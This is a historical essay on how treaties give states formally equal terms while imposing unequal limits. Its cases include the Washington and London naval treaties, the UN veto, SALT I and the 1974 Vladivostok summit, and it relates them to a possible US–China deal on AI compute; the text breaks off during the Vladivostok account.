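# How treaties give states formal equality under unequal limits, and which methods could apply to AI compute

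## Formal equality and unequal limits: the basic terms

Arms control treaties, and some agreements on nuclear energy and the climate, limit what states may own or do. The states that sign them usually start with unequal numbers of warships, missiles or reactors, so almost any limit will leave one state with less than another or burden one more heavily. Negotiators have to find numbers that every government can tolerate and word them so that every government can defend them in public. A government may reject a limit it could otherwise accept because the wording ranks its country below a rival.

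Rohan Mukherjee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, argues in *Rising powers and their desire for status* (LSE, 2022) that a state growing in power wants the established powers to recognise it as an equal, and will accept material costs to get that recognition. If they shut it out or treat it unfairly, it may reject even rules that would benefit it. One of his examples is the Declaration of Paris of 1856, an agreement on the law of war at sea. The United States had earlier proposed its own rules to the European powers, which rejected them. Britain and France then put much the same rules into the Declaration and added a ban on privateering, the use of privately owned ships to attack an enemy's shipping. The American government refused to join, although Mukherjee judges that joining would have served its interests.

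The example is not clear evidence that status mattered, because an American government could have refused the ban on military grounds alone. The ban applied to every state, but it was a far greater loss for a country with a small navy than for Britain. Mukherjee's book *Ascending order* (2022) adds two more cases, Japan's acceptance and later rejection of naval limits and India's dealings with the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Three cases can show that status sometimes matters to governments, but not how often it decides the outcome, because status and security so often favor the same choice.

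### Equal in wording, unequal in effect

*Formal equality* means that the treaty text gives the parties the same rights, duties or numbers. *Substantive inequality* means that the treaty leaves one party with more capability, or requires it to give up less, regardless of the text. The *leading state* is the party that, at signature, has more of what the treaty limits, and the *lagging state* is the party that has less.

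Suppose state A has 100 missiles, state B has 40, and all the missiles are alike. Each rule below has the same wording for both states, though the resulting limits can be very unequal.

| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A gives up | B gives up | A's stock divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Equal ceiling of 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal cut of 50 percent | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
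| Equal cut of 30 missiles | 70 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 7 |

Under the equal ceiling, both states end up with the same number of missiles, but A does all the dismantling. The percentage cut removes more missiles from A than from B, but it keeps the ratio between them the same, so B stays behind. Cutting 30 missiles from each side nearly triples the ratio of A's missiles to B's, and cutting 40 from each would disarm B completely while leaving A with 60.

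When two states start with different stocks, some substantive inequality is unavoidable. A starts 60 missiles ahead of B, so ending level would require A to give up 60 more than B, while equal cuts would leave A 60 ahead. Negotiators can only choose the kind of inequality and how plainly to show it in the text.

The height of a ceiling matters as much as whether it is equal. At 70, A would have to scrap 30 missiles while B gained the right to build 30. At 120, neither state would scrap anything, and A would stay ahead unless B could afford to catch up. Dunn, Baklitskiy and Zhao (2021), in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategic Arms Control*, mention a real example of a high ceiling from 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit of 880 long-range sea-launched cruise missiles, although the Soviet Union had far fewer and did not plan to build up to the limit.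 The leading state gives up little by granting a right that the lagging state will probably never use, and the lagging state's government can still point to an equal number.

The choice between a ceiling and a percentage cut divided East and West for years. In 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened talks in Vienna on reducing their troops in Central Europe. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, puts the Western count at the start of the talks at 925,000 ground troops for the Pact and 777,000 for NATO. NATO wanted a common ceiling of about 700,000, which would have required the Pact to remove about 225,000 soldiers and NATO about 77,000. The Pact proposed instead that each side cut its troops by about 17 percent, which on the Western count would have left the Pact with roughly 768,000 and NATO with 645,000.

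Each alliance could call its own rule the equal one. In 1976 the Pact also claimed that the two sides were already level, putting its own ground forces at 805,000, more than 150,000 below the Western estimate. Two years later it accepted the 700,000 ceiling in principle, on condition that the West accept its figures, which would have required it to withdraw only about 105,000 soldiers. The parties had now agreed on a formally equal rule, but they still disputed the troop count it would apply to, and the talks never produced a treaty.

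### Sovereign equality and the veto

The idea that a treaty should treat states alike has a legal basis in Article 2(1) of the 1945 United Nations Charter, which founds the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". Sovereign equality means that no state is under another's authority. Each takes on obligations by its own consent, and the law binds small and large states in the same way. Article 18 accordingly gives every member one vote in the General Assembly.

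The same document gives five states more power than the rest. Article 23 names China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), the United Kingdom and the United States as permanent members of the Security Council, the body that can order sanctions or military action. Article 27 starts from formal equality by giving each Council member one vote. It then requires, for every decision that is not procedural, nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any one of the five can therefore block such a decision by voting against it, a power known as the veto, although the Charter does not use that word.

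Smaller states saw the contradiction between sovereign equality and great-power privileges while the UN Charter was still a draft. *Sovereign Equality* (Koskenniemi and Kari, 2020) quotes the Dutch government's complaint of January 1945 that the plan asked smaller powers to "perpetuate and legalise an existing de-facto position of inferiority". The Dutch knew they were weaker than the Soviet Union, but they objected to making that weakness permanent in law. Turkey proposed that the General Assembly, where votes were equal, should have the last word on peace and security. The smaller states signed reluctantly, because without those privileges the great powers would not have joined and there would have been no security organisation. States that emerged from colonial rule kept pressing for limits on the veto (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

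Sovereign equality gives a state the right to refuse a treaty, but no right to an equal share of anything. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015), in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, argue that equality before the law does not guarantee equal resources, and that even a law that courts apply equally can favour some states over others. They also explain that powerful states accept equal wording because an agreement will last only if weaker parties believe that the strong will not exploit them later. In their account, powerful states commit to respecting the rights of the weak, and in return they take most of the gains and shape the procedures in their own favour.

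The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's world court, considered whether equal wording is enough in *Ecoles minoritaires*, its 1935 advisory opinion on minority schools in Albania. Albania had promised its minorities the same treatment as other citizens "in law and in fact", and then abolished private schools for the whole population. The government saw no breach, since the rule was the same for everyone. The Court disagreed because the Greek minority would lose the only schools that met its needs, while the majority would find suitable ones in the state system. It said equality in fact could require different treatment for people in different situations. The Albanian law was a *uniform rule with unequal effect*, which is a rule worded alike for all that burdens some parties much more than others. Later treaties repeated this pattern on a larger scale. But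 the opinion rested on a specific promise about people inside one country, and no general rule of international law obliges states to make their treaties equal in fact.

### Who has to accept the text

Dunn, a former American arms control official, writes in the paper with Baklitskiy and Zhao that negotiators need terms that satisfy allies and, even more, many different groups "back home".

In the lagging state these groups include the public and the armed forces. Officers want to know what they may keep and build, while the public is more likely to notice rank. A government can sometimes satisfy its officers with a lower limit that suits their plans and still be unable to defend the lower number to its citizens. Equal wording makes the limit easier to defend to them, but a lagging state does not always want it. Zhao, writing about nuclear arms, reports that China has no domestic consensus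 on whether it would prefer formal recognition as a peer of the United States or as a lesser military power. Parity would bring prestige, but it would also draw attention to China's military potential and fit poorly with its claim to be rising peacefully.

The leading state's legislature may have to ratify the treaty or fund the forces that remain. Dunn recalls that past agreements often set off domestic quarrels over who got the better deal. Legislators may refuse any number that looks lower than the rival's, even when an advantage elsewhere makes up for it. The US Congress took roughly this position after the first nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union in 1972. Negotiators therefore can't simply console the lagging state with a higher number in a category that matters little, because the leading state's legislature may object to that number too. An equal number is often the only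 one that both governments can get accepted at home.

Other states are the third audience. Allies want to know that a deal will not weaken the protection they rely on, and governments that may have to join later watch for a ranking that could apply to them, as the Dutch did in 1945. The parties also value these states' approval. Zhao notes that public support for arms control helps a country look like a responsible power.

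Equal duties that require unequal action can serve all these readers at once, and Dunn finds that most arms control obligations have taken this form. Power sets the range of terms a state might accept, and wording helps to decide whether it signs within that range. This position is more defensible than a harsher view that Zhao describes as common in some countries, in which the weak accept the obligations they must and the strong impose those they can. If the harsher view were entirely true, wording would make no difference. The Vienna talks lend it some support, since no formula could persuade the Pact to give up a lead it denied having.

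### Seven methods

Negotiators have used at least seven methods to make unequal limits acceptable.

| Method | What the negotiators do | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Give a state a concession in one area in return for a lower limit in another | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 |
| Equal ceiling with freedom to mix | Set one maximum for every party and let each choose which types of weapon fill it | SALT and START, the US–Soviet nuclear arms treaties |
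| General rule aimed at one state | Word a limit for a whole group when its main purpose is to bind one member | Limits on German arms, 1951 to 1992 |
| Uniform ban | Forbid everyone an activity that latecomers still need | Nuclear test bans |
| Promise by the privileged | Let some states keep what the others renounce, against a promise to negotiate it away | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Sunset | End an unequal limit on a fixed date | Iran nuclear deal of 2015 |
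| Self-set pledge | Let each state choose its own target and submit it in a common form | US and Chinese climate pledges |

Only some of these methods produce formal equality. Equal ceilings, general rules and uniform bans apply the same words or numbers to every state, and self-set pledges give every state the same right to choose. Offsets, promises and sunset clauses leave the inequality explicit, but give the lagging state compensation, a commitment or an end date in return for accepting it. Negotiators can also combine methods. At Vienna, NATO asked for an equal ceiling, and in 1975 it added an offset, offering to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 aircraft and 36 missile launchers if the Warsaw Pact accepted the larger troop cut.

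The United States and China may soon face the same problem over artificial intelligence. In September 2026 they agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the subject, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States probably has at least nine times as much *compute* (the processing power used to train and run AI models) as China. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place.

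## The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930: a lower ratio with compensation

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building the large fleets they had started during it, and Britain had to build to keep up. The American government called a conference in Washington in November 1921 to stop the race. Its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers lay down no new battleships for ten years, scrap those under construction, and hold the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6, often shortened at the time to 5-5-3.

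The treaty they signed in February 1922, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), converted the ratio into tonnage limits. Article IV limited capital ships, meaning warships of more than 10,000 tons or with guns wider than 8 inches, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Article VII gave Japan the same 60 percent in aircraft carriers, 81,000 tons against 135,000. The treaty did not give Japan formal equality with the two larger powers, and its lower rank was plain from the text of Article IV.

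The treaties gave Britain parity with the United States, which disguised the loss of its naval lead. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. The British accepted parity because they could only have come third in an unlimited race. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the naval treaties let Britain hand over its supremacy "under the guise of conceding 'parity'", with little friction and hardly anyone noticing. Britain therefore received formal equality as it was losing its lead, while Japan, which was catching up, did not.

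### Why 70 percent

Japan's naval planners had calculated that they needed at least 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, close to their own bases. As 1914-1918-online explains, American planners had reached a similar estimate and therefore wanted to keep Japan below 70 percent. Before the conference, the US Navy's senior advisory body, the General Board, had asked for a fleet twice the size of Japan's. It then suggested limits of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 tons for Japan, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*.

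Hughes kept that 60 percent but set the ceilings about half as high, which narrowed the gap between the American and Japanese fleets from 400,000 tons to 210,000. Seventy percent of the American ceiling of 525,000 tons would have given Japan 367,500 tons, only 52,500 more than it received. The difference equaled one and a half battleships of the maximum size the treaty allowed, but both navies thought those ships could decide a war.

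### The fortification freeze

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, had to decide whether to sign. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes the minutes of Kato's meeting with Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour on 2 December 1921. Kato told them he still thought Japan was entitled to 70 percent but did not want to argue the technical case. Instead he asked, if he conceded 60 percent, "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people?"

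He then said it would help him if the United States agreed to build no more fortifications in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, because news of American fortifications on Pacific islands always alarmed Japan. In return, Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and Oshima as they were. He warned that he would find 60 percent hard to accept even with this agreement.

Hughes doubted that the American public would give up the right to fortify its own territory. He would consider a freeze only if it bound every party and Japan accepted the rest of the package, including the ratio. In the resulting Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in listed Pacific territories, or to enlarge the repair facilities and coast defences already there. They could still replace worn-out equipment. The American list included Guam, the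 Philippines and the Aleutians, but Hughes had kept Hawaii off it. Japan's list had grown to include the Kuriles, the Bonins and the Loochoo (Ryukyu) islands, and Britain's list included Hong Kong.

Article XIX was a uniform rule, but its effects were unequal. Japan's main bases were close to any likely battlefield and on its home islands, which the freeze did not cover. Hawaii was the nearest place where the United States could still build a major base. The freeze therefore favoured Japan, while the treaty's openly unequal ratio favoured the United States.

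*A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, an American naval analysis reprinted by Teaching American History, puts Guam 3,300 miles beyond Hawaii and Manila another 1,500 miles beyond Guam. Both are less than 1,400 miles south of Japan's major naval bases. A battle fleet could sail from Hawaii to Guam if it was sure of finding fuel there, but it could not reach the Philippines without refuelling on the way. The article estimated that with Guam undefended, Japan could seize the island and most of the Philippines within about two weeks. The American fleet, whatever its size, would then be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii and would need about three years to win back a base.

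Distance could narrow the gap between the fleets. With the whole American fleet on the scene, Japan has 6 units of strength against 10. If a seventh of the American fleet is missing, because ships are under repair in Hawaii or guarding fuel convoys, Japan has 6 against about 8.6, or 70 percent, the ratio its navy had asked for. If 40 percent is missing, the two fleets are level. The 1922 article, whose author was plainly alarmed by the freeze, went much further and called the result virtually complete American disarmament in the Far East. The U.S. Naval Institute claims more modestly that Japan's odds in battle improved because an advancing American fleet would be weaker without forward bases. Even on this modest reading, losing a seventh of the fleet's usable strength over 5,000 miles seems plausible.

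The United States probably gave up less in the freeze than Japan gained. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, Admiral William Standley pointed out that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and an army general called them indefensible. If Congress was never going to pay for a major base at Guam or Manila, Hughes gave up a right that the United States would not have used. Kato still gained something for Japan, because its planners no longer had to prepare for such a base.

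### The Mutsu and the exit terms

Kato also wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes's plan would have scrapped. The Japanese public had largely paid for it through donations, and Kato said it had steamed 500 miles under its own power and entered service two days before the meeting. In the final bargain, Japan kept the 33,800-ton *Mutsu* and gave up the older, 20,800-ton *Settsu*. The United States then completed two new battleships in place of two old ones, and Britain won the right to build two while scrapping four.

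These exchanges left the balance almost unchanged. By the tonnages listed in the treaty, Japan's battle fleet would have been 57.6 percent as large as the American one without the swap, and it was 57.3 percent as large after all the changes. Both figures are below 60 percent because Article IV set the ratio for future replacements, and the existing ships did not match it exactly. The concession on the *Mutsu* gave Kato something to show at home but no military gain over the United States.

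Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936, and after that until two years from the day any party gave notice. A government that wanted to leave at the earliest date had to give notice by the end of 1934. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all of them, so Japan could not drop the ratio without also ending the freeze on Pacific fortifications, and the United States could not fortify Guam unless it gave up the limit on Japan's fleet.

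### Did compensation or money persuade Japan?

Most accounts say Japan accepted the lower ratio in exchange for the freeze. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Kato agreed to the American figure but asked for something in return, and 1914-1918-online describes Article XIX as compensation for the inferior ratio. Another explanation is that Japan could not afford to refuse. The 1922 article from Teaching American History put the Japanese navy's share of national revenue at nearly half, against less than a tenth for the American navy. That is a critic's estimate and may well be too high, but Kato himself defended the treaty to his officers by citing national finance and good relations with the United States.

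The timing gives some support to the financial explanation. In November 1921, before he proposed the freeze to Hughes, Kato told the press that Japan wanted "slightly greater than 60 percent" in general tonnage, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He was already close to the American number, and at the meeting of 2 December he asked for help in defending a concession, which suggests that he expected to make it.

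Cost alone does not explain why Japan accepted the lower ratio, however. Most of the savings came from the ten-year halt in building and would have been almost as large at 70 percent. Kato had also resisted the ratio on its own for weeks before he proposed the fortification freeze. Most likely, cost and the prospect of an American building race made Japan need a treaty, and Article XIX let Kato argue that this one was safe. Nobody can know whether he would have signed without the article, since Hughes agreed to the freeze before the question arose.

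### The London Treaty of 1930

The Washington Treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the powers could still compete in those. The same three governments agreed to limit them in London in April 1930. They also extended the halt in battleship building to 1936 and agreed to dispose of nine older capital ships: five British, three American and one Japanese. That left Britain and the United States with 15 each and Japan with 9, a ratio of exactly 10:10:6.

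The ratios for the smaller ships varied by type. The table gives the limits from Article 16 of the treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and Japan's share, calculated from those limits. Heavy cruisers here are those with guns over 6.1 inches in calibre.

| Type | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of United States |
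|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan's overall tonnage came within about 1,300 tons of the 70 percent that its navy had wanted since before 1921, but it got barely 60 percent in heavy cruisers, the most powerful ships in the table.

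Article 18 temporarily kept Japan's share above that number by delaying three American ships. The United States planned to have fifteen heavy cruisers, totalling 150,000 tons, by 1935. It could build three more, but could not finish them before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. If each of the three displaces 10,000 tons, Japan's share changes as follows.

| Earliest date | American heavy cruisers | American tons | Japan's share at 108,400 tons |
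|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 150,000 | 72.3% |
| 1936 | 16 | 160,000 | 67.8% |
| 1937 | 17 | 170,000 | 63.8% |
| 1938 | 18 | 180,000 | 60.2% |

The 1930 treaty's limits on heavy cruisers expired on 31 December 1936. The United States could not lawfully reach its 180,000 tons by then, because the treaty barred it from completing its last two cruisers before 1937 and 1938 respectively. American negotiators could show the Senate a table with Japan at 60 percent of the American tonnage, while Japanese negotiators could tell their navy that the actual ratio would stay above 70 percent until 1936 and would not fall to 60 while the treaty lasted.

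Both sides had also given something up. The British minister for the navy told the House of Commons, in a speech reported in Papers Past's *First Lord Explains*, that the United States had come to London with a programme of 23 heavy cruisers. Japan's twelve would have been about half that number. In return for a smaller American programme, Japan stayed at twelve and dropped its plans to build more while the United States caught up.

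Article 18 also let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of the three delayed heavy cruisers. Taking this option all three times would bring the US total to 541,698 tons, two tons short of Britain's, which explains the odd figure. The article thus gave the United States a way to claim parity with Britain, as well as giving Japan its better ratio.

Submarines were the only category in the table in which Japan had the same limit as both larger navies. Article 17 let each party transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 percent of the limit for the type it was adding to. Japan could therefore build about 10,000 extra tons of either type by giving up the same amount of the other. This was an early, narrow form of freedom to mix, and it excluded heavy cruisers, the type in dispute.

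Under Article 23, the parties would meet again in 1935 to frame a new treaty, and none of the present terms "shall prejudice the attitude" of any of them at that conference. Such a *no-prejudice clause* states that accepting a term now does not bind a party's position in later talks. The clause let Japan accept 60 percent in heavy cruisers for six years without conceding that 60 percent was right, but it also gave opponents of the ratio a date to prepare for. The United States and the Soviet Union included a no-prejudice clause in their Interim Agreement of 1972.

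Japanese naval officers who opposed the limits were already organising. Kato had kept such officers quiet in 1921, but he died in 1923. In 1930 the cabinet accepted the cruiser compromise while Prime Minister Hamaguchi was also acting navy minister, and many officers never forgave the decision. From that year, opponents in the navy challenged the treaties openly.

### The common upper limit

By late 1934, when the powers held preliminary talks in London, Japan's government had stopped seeking a better ratio and wanted to end the ratio system. That November its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, told an American audience that the system was inappropriate and that all navies should have a common upper limit, as Papers Past's *No Ratios* reported.

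The British tried to meet the demand through the wording of a new treaty. The State Department document *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* describes the proposal, which the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, called a "face-saving formula". The preamble would recognise the parties' equal sovereign rights, and the articles would fix maximum building programmes at existing levels. Japan would have had formal equality under the old ratio. The Americans had less patience with concerns about prestige. Norman Davis, who led their delegation, remarked that the United States did not feel diminished by having a smaller army than Japan.

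Japan's ambassador in London, Tsuneo Matsudaira, rejected the formula. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), Simon reports him as saying that Japan would not accept "shadow without substance". Matsudaira added that if the others agreed to a common limit, Japan would never build up to it. By that account, Japan wanted the right to an equal fleet but not the fleet itself, and the other powers would have given up little by granting the right, as the United States did with cruise missiles in 1991. But Matsudaira also doubted that his government would sign a binding building programme. This suggests that Japan wanted room to build as well, since a government that cared only about rank could have accepted an equal right and firmly promised not to use it.

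The American government did not explore the offer. Davis told the British that it was better to let the Japanese delegates "go home empty-handed", because if they brought anything back, the militarists would claim that they had both escaped the treaty and won a diplomatic victory. Robert Craigie, a British official at the talks, thought that an open Anglo-American front would hurt the Japanese moderates, whose best argument was that no such front existed yet. Neither view was really tested, because by then Japan had announced that it would end the treaty anyway.

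Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to leave the Washington Treaty at the earliest date allowed. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan's policy was to end the ratio system and that it could not allow the treaty to continue. Article XIX's freeze on fortifications was still in force, and Matsudaira had told Simon that Japan would probably like to keep it. So Japan still valued the compensation but no longer accepted the ratio. The freeze had made a smaller fleet safer, but it did not change the lower rank that Article IV gave Japan. This fits Mukherjee's argument that rising states care about recognition, although the demand for parity also suited officers who wanted more ships.

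The formal conference opened in London in December 1935, already deadlocked. TIME's *Naval Conference Dooms Double Barrels* reported that Admiral Osami Nagano, Japan's chief delegate, insisted on parity before anything else and rejected an American proposal to cut all navies by 20 percent. That cut would have left Japan's ratio at 60 percent.

In January 1936 the Americans gave their reasons for refusing the common limit in a statement included in Davis's telegram *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. They argued that equal fleets would not give equal security, because a country's safety also depended on its coastline, its bases and its distance from rivals and from its own possessions. In their view, equal security meant that each country was stronger than the others in its own waters, which required unequal navies. Later that year Davis (1936), in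 *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that Japan's plan would change the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. In capital ships, 3-3-3 would have required the United States to scrap 210,000 tons of its allowance, while 5-5-5 would have let Japan add the same amount to its own.

The American case on security was strong. If 70 percent was enough for Japan to win in the western Pacific, as its own navy had calculated, 100 percent was far more than it needed for defence. But the argument also committed the United States to denying Japan equality permanently, since, as Davis's statement put it, "it is not possible to change geography". Fifteen years earlier, in 1921, Kato had used geography to ask for more than 60 percent.

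After Nagano's delegation walked out, the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty in March 1936 that had no ratios or national totals (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). It limited individual ships to 35,000 tons for a battleship, 23,000 for an aircraft carrier and 2,000 for a submarine. Battleship guns could be no wider than 14 inches, or 16 if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Each party would announce its building plans every year and wait four months before laying down a ship. If an outsider built beyond the limits, the parties could too. Under Article 29, nothing in the treaty would be a precedent.

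These rules were equal for everyone, but Japan still did not sign. Matsudaira had said in 1934 that Japan would find it hard to accept limits on types of ship without limits on totals, because it might need to choose its types freely. His objection makes sense for a smaller navy, because a state that cannot match its rival in numbers may want to build bigger ships, and a cap on size prevents this while leaving the rival free to build more.

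In 1936 Britain asked whether Article XIX, the freeze on Pacific fortifications, could continue as a separate agreement. American officials refused at the meeting that Pell recorded. One of them, Eugene Dooman, had concluded from the minutes of 1921 that the freeze was largely a concession to Japan and that the United States should not renew it without getting something in return. The ratio and the freeze both lapsed on 31 December 1936.

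## SALT and START: equal ceilings over different forces

In May 1972 the United States accepted a limit that left it with fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union. The limit was part of the Interim Agreement, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that began in 1969. The agreement covered submarine-launched ballistic missiles and land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach one country from the other. It allowed the Soviet Union about 2,360 launchers and the United States 1,710, or 72 percent of the Soviet number. Japan's navy had once asked for nearly the same share, but unlike Japan, the United States was stronger than its rival by several other measures.

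The main text of the SALT I Interim Agreement gives no launcher total for either party. In the version that the Federation of American Scientists publishes as *Interim Agreement* (1972), Article I forbids both parties to start building new land-based launchers, and Article III limits their submarine launchers to the number already in service or under construction. These terms were the same for both parties, but the forces they froze were unequal. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) puts the American force at 1,054 launchers on land and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet force at an estimated 1,618 and 740. Unequal numbers appear only in a protocol on submarines, which allowed the United States up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950. Each had to scrap an older launcher for every one it added, so neither country's overall total could grow.

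### The unwritten offset

Gerald Ford, who became president in 1974, explained in his memoirs why the United States could accept these numbers. In the passage reprinted in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*, he pointed out that the agreement did not limit bombers and that the American bomber force was far larger. The agreement also did not limit MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States had fitted them to almost half its missiles, while the Soviet Union had not fitted them to any. Ford conceded that Soviet missiles carried bigger warheads.

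The Soviet Union treated its extra launchers as compensation for advantages held by the United States and its allies. It objected to America's "forward-based systems", the nuclear-armed aircraft and submarines that could strike Soviet territory from bases in Europe and Asia. It also wanted to count the submarines of America's allies. Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov declared that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines, and that the Soviet Union would build more if the allies did. In his view, the submarine limits "only partially" made up for the American advantage in basing. The American delegation answered that it did not accept these considerations, and the United States signed the agreed limits while denying that they were compensation.

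When an offset is left out of the treaty, the two governments don't have to agree on its value, but nothing keeps it in place. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, dates the first Soviet ICBM with MIRVs to 1974. From then on the Soviet Union could challenge the American advantage in warheads, while the freeze preserved the gap in launchers. Japan's compensation in 1922 was more secure because it was an article of the treaty.

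The agreement's five-year term limited the damage. Under Article VII, its obligations also could not "prejudice the scope or terms" of later limits, much as the London Treaty had provided in 1930. The American delegation put pressure on the next round by warning that if no fuller agreement followed within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a companion treaty limiting missile defences.

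### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, did not accept that American bombers and warheads made up for having fewer missile launchers. When President Richard Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to Congress, Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits (Krepon, *The Jackson Amendment*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress*, 1972).

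The amendment became part of Public Law 92-448, in which Congress approved the Interim Agreement (U.S. Congress, 1972). The law also endorsed a declaration by Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that peaceful relations required respect for each other's security based on "the principle of equality". Congress, Nixon and Brezhnev all supported equality but disagreed over what to count.

Jackson himself measured equality in several ways. On 3 August 1972 he asked for the United States and the Soviet Union to have equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. By 14 August he wanted equal launchers with an allowance for *throw-weight*, the weight a missile can carry to its target, in which the Soviet Union led. In September he added intercontinental bombers. Counting bombers cut the Soviet lead from 638 launchers to 220, on figures that the two governments agreed for November 1978.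 His word "intercontinental" left out the shorter-range American aircraft in Europe, which the Soviet Union most wanted to include. Krepon thinks Jackson deliberately chose a principle that few senators could oppose, so that he could later judge any treaty by it.

The Nixon administration told Congress that the US lead in warheads, bombers, bases and technology made up for the launcher gap, then backed Jackson's amendment. A *Baltimore Sun* editorial, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), pointed out that the Pentagon was meanwhile recommending "technological superiority" because the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers. The editorial found this confusing, but a government can ask for equal numbers and still try to field better weapons within them.

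The amendment was legally only a request. But a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block one, and 56 had just voted against accepting lower numbers.

### Vladivostok: equal numbers or a differential

Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 to settle the outline of a second agreement, SALT II. According to Ford's memoir, they could either give both sides the same numbers or agree on a *differential*, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more missiles with MIRVs for the United States. Ford's defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted equal numbers but did not expect the Soviet Union to agree.

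Brezhnev had already suggested a way to make the limits equal in the treaty but unequal in practice. According to the State Department's record of the first day, the treaty would give each side 2,400 launchers, and Ford would promise in a separate letter not to build the last 200 before the end of 1985. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, called this extremely dangerous in the American political climate. He added that a letter might not bind the next president, especially if Congress did not know about it.

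Ford's plan instead wrote a temporary inequality into the treaty. The United States would stay at 2,200 launchers until the end of 1983, while the Soviet Union had 2,400, and would then be free to reach 2,400 by 1985. Brezhnev asked about a gap for the whole period. Kissinger replied that he would personally prefer that on strategic grounds and had suggested it to Ford. He said the last 200 American launchers "would not be very good systems", because the United States could reach 2,400 only by keeping old bombers and submarines in service. Ford agreed with Kissinger on the substance, but said that Congress and the public would not accept unequal numbers and that his opponents could use them to elect an administration less committed to good relations with Moscow.

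Kissinger may have exaggerated to please his host, since Ford wrote in his memoir that Kissinger urged him to hold out for equality. Still, negotiators gain little by telling the other side that its proposal makes sense, and Ford also told Brezhnev that it did. The episode is unusually clear evidence that equal wording matters, because security and status for once favoured different choices. Ford and Kissinger saw military merit in the unequal terms but rejected them because of how the numbers would look at home.

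Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that his side would also face questions about American bases in Europe and about British and French nuclear weapons. Ford offered to stop using the Spanish port of Rota as a base for nuclear submarines. Later that day Brezhnev gave up the letter and the differential, and proposed 2,400 launchers and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side for the full term of the agreement. "Both you and we could easily explain this to our peoples," he said. At Gromyko's prompting he added freedom to mix, so each side could choose how to divide its missiles between land and sea.

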